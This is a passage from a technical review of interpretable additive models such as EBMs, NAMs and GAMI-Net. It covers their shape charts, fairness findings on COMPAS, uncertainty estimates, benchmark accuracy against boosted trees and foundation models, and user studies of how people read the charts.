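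Pfeuffer and colleagues point out that, in models that add the effect of an image to the effects of ordinary features such as age, decorrelating the image's contribution from age changes what that contribution estimates. It moves towards the part of the image's effect that age can't predict. If age changes the brain and those changes raise the risk of a disease, decorrelation removes that part of the effect from the image's contribution. Whether this is desirable depends on the question, so a lower concurvity score doesn't by itself make a chart more truthful.

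### A flat curve for race

Chang and colleagues (2021) trained nine kinds of GAM on ten classification datasets with 457 to 284,807 rows. The EBM, XGBoost limited to single-split trees, splines, and the fused lasso additive model (FLAM) all had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866. FLAM gives every value of a feature its own height on the curve and penalizes differences between neighbouring heights, so its curves have flat stretches with occasional jumps. None of the nine models was a neural network, so the results don't directly apply to NAMs or GAMI-Net.

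The COMPAS dataset contains records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with six features for predicting who will reoffend. The four models and the best-first EBM, which always puts the next tree on the most useful feature, all had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. The variation between test splits was several times larger than these differences. Yet the spline and FLAM showed a strong effect of race, while the best-first EBM showed almost none. The spline and FLAM also differed from each other, since predicted risk rose steeply with the length of the defendant's stay in custody in the spline but did not change with it in FLAM.

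Best-first boosting can hide a feature's modest effect when a related feature has a stronger one, as seems to have happened with race. The effect of race is still in the predictions, but as part of other features' curves. A flat chart for race is therefore no evidence that a model treats racial groups alike. The ordinary EBM, which rotated through the features, showed a clear effect of race. Chang and colleagues claim only that its chart gives people a better chance of noticing a possible bias, not that it is closer to the causal truth.

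They also checked whether the sparse variant predicts worse for small groups. The table gives the cross-entropy loss (lower is better) for some groups, using the datasets' own labels.

| Dataset | Group | People in the dataset | EBM | Best-first EBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| COMPAS | White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
| COMPAS | Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.5% |
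| COMPAS | Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| COMPAS | Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |
| Adult | Everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% |
| Adult | White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% |
| Adult | Indian/Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.1% |
| Adult | Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% |

The COMPAS figures for the smallest groups are very weak evidence. Each test split held 15% of the rows, which is about five Asian defendants and one or two Native Americans, and the two groups' losses changed in opposite directions. The Adult census data are better evidence because even the smallest group has about 40 people in each split. But the sparse model was worse for everyone in that dataset, so only loss increases well above 5% suggest a disadvantage specific to small groups.

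Removing race from the ordinary EBM is a cleaner test. On the Adult dataset, it raised the loss for the Indian/Eskimo group by 5.6% and the overall loss by only 0.15%. The group makes up 1% of the data, so even a large error for its members hardly affects the average.

That is a reason to be cautious about any rule that deletes terms based on overall error. GAMI-Net's pruning accepts an increase of up to 1% in held-out loss, so it could drop race from both datasets, since removing race raised the overall loss by 0.10% on COMPAS. The study did not include GAMI-Net, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

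### Steps or smooth curves?

When an EBM and a spline disagree about a sudden jump, the AUC rarely shows which is right. In the intensive-care data, the EBM's curve for PFratio, a lung measurement, drops at 332, the average filled in for missing values. FLAM, which doesn't use trees, shows the same drop, so a model can find it without trees if its curves can jump. The AUC was 0.834 for the EBM and FLAM and 0.828 for the spline, a difference smaller than the variation between test splits.

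Chang and colleagues then tested which method best recovers known curves. They kept the features of six real datasets and generated new outcomes from five trained models: an EBM, XGBoost, FLAM, a spline and a logistic regression. Each method tended to do best on outcomes generated by its own kind of model. For example, the false jumps in the EBM's blood pressure curve appeared when the spline had generated the outcomes.

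Nobody knows in advance which kind of curve a real dataset contains, so Chang and colleagues scored each method by its worst result across the five generators. Scores run from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. FLAM averaged 53.8, XGBoost 52.2, the EBM 38.1 and the spline 35.1. The team recommends tree-based GAMs overall, but on this measure the EBM was only slightly better than the spline. Its lead in their final ranking comes more from its accuracy, from spreading its predictions over many features and from exposing faults in the data.

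The best evidence for preferring smooth curves comes from noisy data. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* tests a smoothed NAM, called LA-NAM, on artificial data with known curves. The ordinary NAM fitted jagged curves to noise, even for a feature with no effect, while LA-NAM followed the true curves and gave the irrelevant feature a flat one. On the MIMIC-III hospital records, LA-NAM's AUC was 0.02 higher than the NAM's. Smoothing probably matters most in small datasets, which Chang and colleagues mostly left out.

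Neural networks don't always give smooth curves. With ReLU units they can miss a real jump, as in the toy test with random probabilities, but here a NAM's curves were too jagged. The same happened on a set of 10,000 loans, where Zhang and colleagues compared a NAM with GP-NAM, their additive model built from cosine waves. GP-NAM's curve for the ratio of debt to income was easy to read, with the risk of default staying low up to a ratio of about 20% and then rising. The NAM's curves were so uneven that Zhang and colleagues question how interpretable the NAM is. The AUCs were close, at 0.949 for the NAM, 0.952 for GP-NAM and 0.946 for logistic regression.

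Jumpy curves are more useful than smooth ones for checking data, because an analyst who sees a drop at 332 can count the patients with exactly that value and find out where the number came from. If the jump turns out to be noise, the check has taken only a few minutes. A smooth curve is more likely to be right when the relationship is known to be gradual, especially if there are few cases.

### What the error bars cover

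Error bands can show how far to trust a curve, but each method measures only some of the ways the curve could be wrong.

| Method | What makes the band wide | What the band leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bagged EBM | Curves that change with the choice of training rows | Other ways to share credit between features, if every copy shares it alike |
| Ensemble of NAMs trained on the same rows | Curves that change with the random starting weights | The chance that new data would give different curves |
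| Averaged-tree EBM (Fang and colleagues) | Noisy outcomes and few similar cases | Jumps, interactions and noise that varies between cases |
| Bayesian NAM | Weights that the data don't determine well | Trade-offs between the curves of related features |

A bagged EBM's band can be too narrow because each copy trains on 85% of the cases, so the copies share most of their data. For a plain average, the standard deviation across such copies is only √(1/0.85 − 1), or 42%, of the true standard error, so a band of two standard deviations on each side would contain the true average about 60% of the time instead of 95%. This is only a rough guide for an EBM, whose curve is more complicated than an average. Bootstrap copies, each drawn with replacement and as large as the dataset, largely avoid the problem.

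Bagging can also fail to reveal concurvity. An EBM that cycles through the features splits a duplicated feature's effect almost equally between the duplicates in every bagged model, so the error bands are narrow, even though a model that gave one duplicate the whole effect would fit equally well.

The spread between models trained from different starting weights is an even less complete measure of uncertainty. GP-NAM's curves don't depend on the starting weights, so an ensemble of them would have no spread. Its curves are still uncertain, because a new sample of borrowers would change them.

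Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive intervals from theory instead of retraining. They change the boosting so that the model keeps a running average of its trees instead of their sum. As the rounds continue, each curve settles at a fixed formula in which its height at any point is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The weights also give the uncertainty. If the noise in the outcomes has a standard deviation of σ and the weights are r₁, r₂ and so on, the 95% interval for the height is

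height ± 1.96 × σ × √(r₁² + r₂² + …)

A plain average of 100 cases, for example, has 100 weights of 0.01. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.1, which gives the usual standard error of σ/10. In two of the three versions of the method, averaging shrinks the curves, by half if the learning rate is 1, so the software scales both the curves and the intervals back up. Once the data are in bins, the calculation depends on the number of bins, not the number of rows.

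The theory assumes a numerical outcome, noise of the same size everywhere, features that don't overlap too much, and a true function that is a sum of single-feature curves without sudden jumps. The intensive-care and COMPAS models don't qualify because their outcomes are yes-or-no, and the drop at 332 would also violate the assumption about jumps. Fang and colleagues expect to extend the method to yes-or-no outcomes and some interactions. The intervals also apply to the averaged-tree model, so a user can't add them directly to the charts of a standard EBM.

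In tests on artificial data with 1,000 rows and 5 to 20 features, the new method's 95% intervals for the whole model's output had about 95% coverage, while intervals from 250 bootstrapped EBMs had only 29% to 51%. This comparison may be unfair to the bootstrap. The EBMs' RMSE rose only from 0.51 with five features to 0.58 with 20, which suggests that most of the error was noise in the outcomes. Bootstrap intervals describe only how much the model varies, so they were bound to have low coverage if Fang and colleagues counted how often the intervals contained the noisy outcomes. The EBMs also predicted better than the new method, whose RMSE rose from 0.66 to 1.00. On four real datasets with 95 to 127 features, the new method was 11 to 130 times faster than a standard EBM, with similar errors on three of them.

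LA-NAM uses the Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method, to draw an uncertainty band around each curve. After training, it measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their final values. If the fit hardly changes, many different weights are plausible and the band is wide. Each band extends two standard deviations on either side of its curve.

To keep the calculation manageable, LA-NAM treats the weights of different feature networks as unrelated, so it calculates the uncertainty of each curve as if all the others were correct. This makes the bands too narrow, and they are least reliable where concurvity is strongest. For two straight-line effects whose features have a correlation of ρ, the width of the band is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), ignoring the method's preference for small weights. With a correlation of 0.9, the band is only 44% as wide as it should be.

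In the hospital records, bicarbonate and the anion gap, two blood measurements, are linearly related. LA-NAM attributed the whole effect to the anion gap and gave bicarbonate a flat curve, whereas the ordinary NAM used both. LA-NAM's version is simpler and may well be sensible, but an uncertainty band around the flat curve can't show that another model might attribute some of the effect to bicarbonate.

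The alternative is to look at many good models at once. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates the set of all sparse GAMs whose training objective is within 1% of the best, and plots the curves of 100 of them for the intensive-care data. Many of the curves for a feature follow the same trend, while others differ noticeably. This measures disagreement between models directly, but only among sparse GAMs, so it doesn't show what curves a smoother or more jagged method would produce.

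*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* also recommends giving experts several models to choose from, and shows why with an example that has seven artificial features. The outcome depends directly on X₁, X₅ and X₆, but X₅ is the square of X₃ plus a little noise. A NAM with the three correct features had an RMSE of 0.528, and one with X₃ in place of X₅ had 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The test error gives little reason to prefer either model, but someone who knew how X₅ arose could choose between them.

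## How accurate are they, against each other and against unrestricted models?

An EBM with pairwise interactions usually predicts slightly worse than well-tuned boosted trees and clearly worse than the best tabular foundation models of 2026. NAMs and GAMI-Net are harder to rank because the two broadest tests that include EBMs omit them. Most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from smaller studies, several by the models' designers.

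### Interpretable models on 216 datasets

Billa and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of interpretable methods, testing nine on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The datasets came from a public collection, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. They left out its artificial datasets because many come from exact physical formulas and would favour methods that can reproduce those formulas. For each dataset, they trained each model on half of the rows, chose its settings on a quarter and tested it on the last quarter. They did this four times with different test quarters and kept the median result.

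For regression they used R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. The EBM had the best average rank, significantly ahead of every other method. The next group was IGANN, symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula that fits the data) and a polynomial regression that drops weak terms. Single decision trees and the linear models were in the last group. The EBM's lead over symbolic regression was narrow, and it was not significant in a test on the R² scores instead of the ranks.

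This order nearly disappeared for yes-or-no outcomes, where the models were scored by F1. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The EBM kept a small lead, and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as unrelated within each class, did clearly worst. The other five models' scores overlapped so much that their order means little. The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, gave no clearer ranking.

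Billa and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict the performance gap between two methods from traits of the dataset, such as its size and how close to linear it is. This usually worked in regression, and one of the few exceptions was the gap between the EBM and IGANN, probably because the two models are so alike. In classification, the predictions were rarely better than always guessing the average gap. Having many features relative to the number of rows hurt EBMs, IGANN and decision trees, while linear models and symbolic regression held up fairly well.

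All the methods in this study are interpretable, so first place for the EBM doesn't show how much accuracy an additive model gives up.

### Additive models against unrestricted ones

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven common models on ten regression and ten binary classification datasets. Two of the common models, a linear model and a decision tree, are also interpretable. The other five were random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost (both boosted trees), an ordinary neural network, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The team tuned the models over 68,500 training runs and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

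That conclusion means only that a GAM can match the unrestricted models on some datasets, and an average gap could still remain. According to Billa and colleagues, no other GAM in the results beat either the EBM or IGANN on both accuracy and interpretability. Mathias Kraus, a member of Kruschel's team, also helped to create IGANN.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their model, CoGA²M, on far more data. The TALENT benchmark has 100 regression datasets, 120 yes-or-no datasets and 80 with three or more classes, along with published results for about 30 other models. CoGA²M combines a straight line with splines of 4, 16 and 64 knots for each feature. For each pair of features, it multiplies their splines to make a surface. Without any tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in both kinds of classification.

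A model limited to pairs of features can therefore match the accuracy of most unrestricted models. But CoGA²M keeps every pair, which means 435 surfaces for 30 features. Its ranking shows how accurate the additive form can be when the model doesn't have to be readable.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026) reviews published comparisons from 143 papers, covering 430 datasets from fields such as engineering and health. Neither kind of model was consistently better on RMSE, R² or AUC. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows and more features, though this advantage shrank over the years. GAMs did well on smaller datasets. Some of the papers date from the 1990s, long before EBMs, so many of the GAMs were probably splines without pairwise interactions, and many of the networks were probably small. Many papers also left out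 details such as the size of the network.

### How large is the gap now?

The most current figures come from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets (38 for classification and 13 for regression) that its maintainers update as new models appear. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full ranking of 99 entries at the end of October 2026. Many models appear three times, with default settings, with tuned settings, and as an average of several tuned versions. The ranking includes the EBM but not the NAM or GAMI-Net.

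TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system from chess. Two models "play" each dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. A difference of d points means that the higher-rated model should win on a share of datasets equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A random forest with default settings has an Elo rating of 1,000 by definition. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains that Elo gives every dataset equal influence, whatever the scale of its errors. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

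A second measure, improvability, accounts for the size of the difference. It is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given model's, averaged over the datasets. If a model has an RMSE of 10 and the best method has 8, the model's improvability on that dataset is 20%. A lower value is better.

| Model | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 13 regression | Elo, 38 classification | Improvability, all 51 |
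|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model), default | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1,411 | 1,515 | 1,416 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | 1,400 | 1,521 | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost, tuned and averaged | 1,359 | 1,444 | 1,365 | 17.8% |
| EBM, tuned and averaged | 1,254 | 1,150 | 1,302 | 20.6% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 1,105 | 1,268 | 21.2% |
| XGBoost, default | 1,209 | 1,212 | 1,225 | 20.8% |
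| EBM, default | 1,192 | 1,043 | 1,245 | 22.2% |
| LightGBM, default | 1,184 | 1,233 | 1,185 | 21.3% |
| Random forest, default | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned and averaged | 988 | 435 | 1,070 | 33.8% |

At their best settings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of the datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. The EBM's improvability of 20.6% means that its error is about 1.26 times the best one, and LightGBM's 17.1% means that its error is about 1.21 times the best. LightGBM's error is therefore about 4% lower than the EBM's, and by the same calculation Kumo-Tabular's is about 17% lower. These error comparisons are rough because they treat averages over many datasets as if they came from one.

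For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena's error is 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.850, a model with 4% lower error has an AUC of 0.856, and one with 17% lower error has an AUC of about 0.875. The gain of 0.006 is often smaller than the variation between test splits in the studies described earlier, but the gain of about 0.025 is large enough to matter in many uses.

The EBM is much weaker in regression than in classification. LightGBM should beat it on 89% of regression datasets and 66% of classification datasets, and LightGBM's error is about 6.5% lower in regression and 3.4% lower in classification. One likely reason is that numerical outcomes often contain less noise, so the higher-order interactions that the EBM leaves out matter more. The regression ratings are uncertain because they come from only 13 datasets, and the EBM's 95% interval extends about 190 points below its rating.

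This fits the results of Billa and colleagues better than it first appears to. The EBM ranked first among their regression methods, and on TabArena it leads the linear model by more than 700 points in regression. Its lead in classification is about 230 points, which agrees with the less clear ranking that Billa's team found for yes-or-no outcomes.

A ranking may refer to a single EBM or to an average of several. For a numerical outcome, the averaged model is still a GA²M, though it has more pairs if the EBMs chose different ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, averaging the predicted probabilities gives a model that is no longer exactly additive on the log-odds scale. The single tuned EBM is rated only 34 points lower than the averaged model, so averaging adds little accuracy.

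### A gap that is growing

In *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the best method on each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the tuned and averaged EBM's. Sixteen months later, this gap was 20.6%. The same gap for LightGBM grew from 8.3% to 17.1%. The most likely explanation is that the best models improved while EBMs and boosted trees stayed about the same. Elo ratings from the two dates are not directly comparable, because each rating depends on all the other models in the ranking.

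Most of the progress came from foundation models. The ten highest-rated entries in October 2026 are all foundation models with default settings, ahead of every tuned tree model. The benchmark suits them fairly well, since 29 of its 51 datasets have fewer than 10,000 rows and only two have more than 100,000. Pre-training helps most on small datasets, because the model has already learned which patterns are common.

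Some of the 17% may therefore have nothing to do with interactions. A foundation model might also estimate ordinary single-feature effects from a few hundred rows better than boosting can, and an additive model could in principle benefit from the same pretraining. GAMformer, which *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes as the first foundation model for GAMs, takes the training rows as input and produces the shape functions in a single pass, with no boosting or gradient descent on the new data. TabDistill, the method of Jia and colleagues, uses a foundation model only to choose interactions, and its gain over FAST on the Fiat data was much smaller than the gap on TabArena.

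### Why the rankings disagree

Early comparisons by the models' designers often gave different results from later ones, and the most common reason is whether the models included pairwise interactions. On California Housing, Agarwal and colleagues reported an RMSE of 0.562 for a NAM, 0.557 for an EBM and 0.492 for an ordinary neural network, a gap of about 0.07 between the readable models and the unrestricted one. But the NAM had no pairwise interactions, and neither did an EBM with the default settings of the time. In Koike's later tests, an EBM with pairwise interactions reached 0.462, better than the unrestricted network of 2020. The two teams split the data differently, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but most of the apparent loss of accuracy from making the models readable came from leaving out pairwise interactions.

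The same choice reversed the ranking of the EBM and IGANN. The paper that introduced IGANN reported that the model could beat other interpretable models, including the EBM, especially on datasets that were small or had few features. Billa and colleagues found the EBM ahead and traced the difference to the earlier paper's settings, which set the EBM's number of pairs to zero.

Tuning matters almost as much. With default settings, the EBM, LightGBM and XGBoost are within 25 points of one another on TabArena, and in classification the EBM is slightly ahead of both. Tuning and averaging add about 227 points to LightGBM, 150 to XGBoost and only 63 to the EBM. A study that leaves every model at its defaults would therefore show no accuracy loss for the EBM, while one that tunes every model would show a gap. CatBoost is an exception, with a rating of 1,361 even without tuning.

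NAMs, by contrast, need careful tuning. With poorly chosen settings, a NAM can overfit so badly that linear regression beats it. A comparison without tuning will tend to put the NAM near the bottom, while Agarwal and colleagues, who tuned their NAMs and averaged them, found them about as accurate as EBMs. Both results can be correct, because they come from NAMs tuned with different care.

Designers also choose the test datasets and know best how to train their own model. Yang and colleagues, who designed GAMI-Net, tested it on 20 regression datasets and described its accuracy as competitive with the EBM's. The later tests by Hu and colleagues were not fully independent either, and no independent test of GAMI-Net is nearly as large as Billa's study or TabArena.

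Dataset size can also change the order. The documentation of the NodeGAM package, the public version of NODE-GAM, compares it with an EBM, XGBoost limited to single-feature trees and ordinary XGBoost, all at default settings on six datasets. It reports that NodeGAM often does better on the larger ones. Chang and colleagues' paper reached the same conclusion about large datasets. Most of the datasets in TabArena are small, so a network trained by gradient descent might do better than people would assume from its absence from the ranking, but nobody can tell without running it.

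Models look closer or further apart depending on the measure. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored classification by accuracy, the share of cases put in the right class, which ignores how good the probabilities are. A model that gives a patient a 51% risk and one that gives 95% count as making the same prediction. TabArena uses AUC and log-loss, which can show differences between models with the same accuracy. Ranks also hide the size of differences. CoGA²M and the leading models in TALENT were several places apart in the ranking, but on most datasets they all scored only a little above an ordinary neural network.

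### When new cases differ from the training data

Most benchmarks draw test cases at random from the same data as the training cases. In practice, people often use a model on data that differ from the training data, such as patients from another hospital or house prices after a boom.

Billa and colleagues simulated this for regression by leaving a quarter of the outcome's range out of training and then testing on that quarter. For example, a model might train on the cheaper three-quarters of houses and then price the most expensive quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the three best methods. Decision trees and the polynomial regression fell in the ranking, while the lasso, a linear model that drops weak features, held up well.

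A single tree predicts averages of training outcomes, so it can never predict a price above the training range. An additive model can, because it sums the effects of separate features. If the training data include large houses in poor locations and small houses in good ones, the model can add the effects of size and location for a large house in a good location and predict a price higher than any in the data. This probably explains part of the difference, although a model can rank well in such a test and still predict poorly.

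For yes-or-no outcomes, Billa and colleagues changed the share of positive cases between training and test by up to a factor of two, and again found no clear ranking of the models. An additive model is easy to correct after this kind of change. If positives become more common but otherwise look the same, the true log-odds rise by the same amount for everyone, so only the intercept needs to change. For example, when the share goes from 20% to 33%, the odds double from 0.25 to 0.5, and adding log 2 (about 0.69) to the intercept corrects every prediction. The same correction works for any model that predicts log-odds, and in a GAM it leaves every curve unchanged.

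Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a harder kind of shift. They cut a connected region out of the middle of the data, rather than part of the outcome's range, then trained the model on everything outside the region and tested it inside. An evolutionary search moved and reshaped the region until it was as hard as possible for a simple model to predict, usually one that averages the nearest neighbours. They produced such splits for 40 regression datasets with only numerical features, and 22 remained after they dropped those on which both models failed, both did very well, or neither had learned much to begin with.

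CoGA²M lost less R² than LightGBM between the ordinary test and the shifted one on 18 of the 22 datasets. On the concrete data, for example, its R² fell by 0.19 and LightGBM's by 0.46. On average, CoGA²M's drop was 0.25 smaller, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.49.

Two datasets account for much of that average. On laptop prices, LightGBM's R² fell by 2.7 and CoGA²M's by 0.6, and on treasury rates the falls were 1.3 and 0.1. Without those two, the average advantage is about 0.10. The median over all 22 is 0.12, so the advantage is real in this test but smaller than the overall average suggests. The comparison also covers only how much accuracy each model lost, and a model can lose less because it had less to begin with.

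The additive form gives a reason to expect such an advantage. A hole in the middle of the data is a missing combination of values, and the individual values usually still occur in other rows. If the training data have no older patients with high blood pressure, they may still have many older patients and many patients with high blood pressure. An additive model can fit each curve to those patients and add the two contributions. A boosted-tree model uses whatever leaf covers the gap, and that leaf's value may come from quite different patients. The advantage disappears if the two features interact inside the gap, since no model can learn that interaction from data outside it.

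Surfaces are less reliable than curves where data is sparse. Dimitriadis and colleagues noticed that some of CoGA²M's surfaces, such as the one for a footballer's height and release clause (the price at which another club can buy out the player's contract), bend strongly in areas with no data. Their charts mark each training case with a white dot, so a reader can see which parts of a surface have no data.

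The result may not carry over to an EBM, which Dimitriadis and colleagues didn't test. CoGA²M's splines pass smoothly through a gap in a feature's values, whereas an EBM's curve is flat up to the middle of the gap and then jumps. If the data include no one between 40 and 60 and the true risk rises steadily, the EBM treats a 49-year-old like someone of 40 and a 51-year-old like someone of 60. LightGBM has the same weakness, so a comparison between the two would depend mainly on how much the EBM gains from summing its curves.

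BeyondArena, the largest test with realistic shifts, leaves the question open because its ranking of 41 entries includes foundation models, boosted trees and linear models but no EBM, NAM or GAMI-Net. The test, on which Cheng and colleagues also evaluated their model, has 142 datasets, some of which keep whole groups of cases out of training or test on later data than the model trained on.

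## Can people read and check these models?

An additive model's charts show exactly what it computes, but people may still misread them, especially when there are many. Even someone who reads a chart correctly can draw the wrong conclusion if its pattern reflects how the data arose rather than how the world works. The best-known example comes from the pneumonia records.

### Asthma and the risk of death

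In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

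The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' death rate. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have corrected this fault but chose logistic regression instead because it worried about other faults that nobody had found.

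Two decades later, Caruana's group trained a GA²M on 14,199 patients from the project, 10.9% of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. It too learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the pattern now had its own chart, with one height for patients with asthma and another for everyone else. The charts for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, and the researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) reports that nobody had noticed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based method had no rule about it.

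The charts therefore exposed problems that people hadn't known to look for, but only because the readers knew some medicine. A reader who didn't know how hospitals treat asthma might have accepted the curve.

Whether the curve is wrong also depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care that patients normally get. It needs correcting before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

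### Repairing a curve

A user can delete the asthma curve or redraw it. Deleting it gives patients with asthma the same contribution as everyone else, which is still too low because their risk without hospital care is much higher than average. Redrawing the curve so that asthma raises the risk requires a number that isn't in the data, so a clinician has to supply it. The repair can't be confirmed on the test records, because they contain the same effect of intensive care. The corrected model will usually predict them slightly worse than the faulty one.

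Correlated features make editing harder. Suppose, in an invented example, that intensive care lowers the score of patients with asthma by 0.6, and that 40% of patients with chronic lung disease have asthma, against 5% of other patients. If an analyst deletes the asthma column before training, the curve for lung disease takes over part of the effect:

−0.6 × (0.40 − 0.05) = −0.21

This is exact for a numerical outcome and approximate for log-odds. The model now predicts a lower risk for everyone with lung disease, including those who never had asthma.

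Editing after training avoids this only if the asthma curve contains the whole effect. If training left −0.1 of it in the lung-disease curve, that part remains after the user deletes the asthma curve. So the user also has to check the charts of related features, such as lung disease and wheezing, and any surface that includes asthma.

The tool in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* lets experts choose among many curves that fit the data almost equally well, so an edit reduces accuracy only slightly. But it can't offer a curve that clearly conflicts with the data, such as one in which asthma strongly raises the risk.

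### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether data scientists could use such tools to find faults. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted those problems in the Adult census data, which is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Eleven other data scientists each received a notebook with the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and questions to answer. Six used InterpretML's charts of a GAM without pairwise terms, and five used SHAP plots of a LightGBM model. The two models were about equally accurate.

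| Planted problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| The same kind of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples to see how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

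The false ages are the same kind of error as the lung measurements of 332, and they produced a spike in the predictions at 38. The notebook included a direct question about the relationship between age and income, so participants had a reason to look at the right chart, yet most missed the problem. Kaur and colleagues report that people did better with one tool than with the other, but the counts combine both, so they don't measure how well people read EBM charts alone.

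Kaur's group then surveyed 197 data scientists, few of whom could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced charts. They also tended to favour deploying the model even after noticing suspicious results, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less. Three members of the group also helped to build InterpretML, so they had little reason to exaggerate its users' mistakes.

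### How hard is one curve to read?

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) measured the mental effort of reading single curves. The study recruited 83 people online and kept the 57 who answered all five questions of a line-graph test correctly. Nearly a third of the recruits failed the test, so many members of the public may struggle to read such charts.

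The researchers chose 144 curves from a pool of 1,120, which three kinds of GAM had learned from 20 real datasets. They removed the labels and other context, and at least 12 people rated each curve from 1 (very, very low effort) to 9 (very, very high effort). The number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs, explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings, with this formula:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

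A second kink in a curve adds about 0.56 to the predicted effort rating, but a twelfth adds only 0.11. Curves for the same feature from three different GAMs had 4, 6 and 50 kinks, and predicted ratings of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. In a preliminary analysis, more people misread values on the curves with higher predicted effort.

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues used the same nine-point scale in 2020 to study the mental load of model explanations. They counted "visual chunks", the stretches of a curve between changes of direction. Kruschel and colleagues present the number of kinks as the better measure, but chunks explained 85.7% of the variation in their ratings, so the two measures are practically equal.

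Neither measure accounts for whether the curve is right. A spline that smooths over the drop at 332 would get a better rating than the EBM curve that shows it. The study also tested one unlabelled curve at a time and no heat maps, so it can't show how well people read a whole model.

In *Gamut* (2019), professional data scientists used an interactive viewer for GAMs. They wanted to understand models for different reasons, and they adapted their explanations to the audience, often weighing simplicity against completeness, so one fixed set of charts is unlikely to suit everyone.

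### Counting the charts

The models differ greatly in how many charts they produce. The table assumes a dataset with 100 features.

| Model | Curves | Surfaces | Total charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| EBM limited to 20 pairs | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| EBM, default for classification | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| EBM, default for regression | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| GAMI-Net, up to 20 pairs | up to 100 | up to 20 | 8 to 120 |

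The lower figure for GAMI-Net comes from its simulation with 94 useless features, where it kept six curves and two surfaces. On data where every feature matters a little, it might remove almost nothing.

The total also understates the work, because a reader can't study terms one at a time when they share features, as Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*. With 300 surfaces for 100 features, a reader who wants to know what a typical feature such as age does has to combine its curve with six heat maps.

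When a model has fewer than 100 terms, Caruana and colleagues prefer to show them all in a scrollable list, with the most important first and a histogram of the data beside each chart. Their pneumonia model, with 56 terms, is small enough for this, but an EBM with the default settings and 100 features is not. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to work out a model's predictions when it had few features. Showing too much detail could also lead people to accept a model's mistakes.

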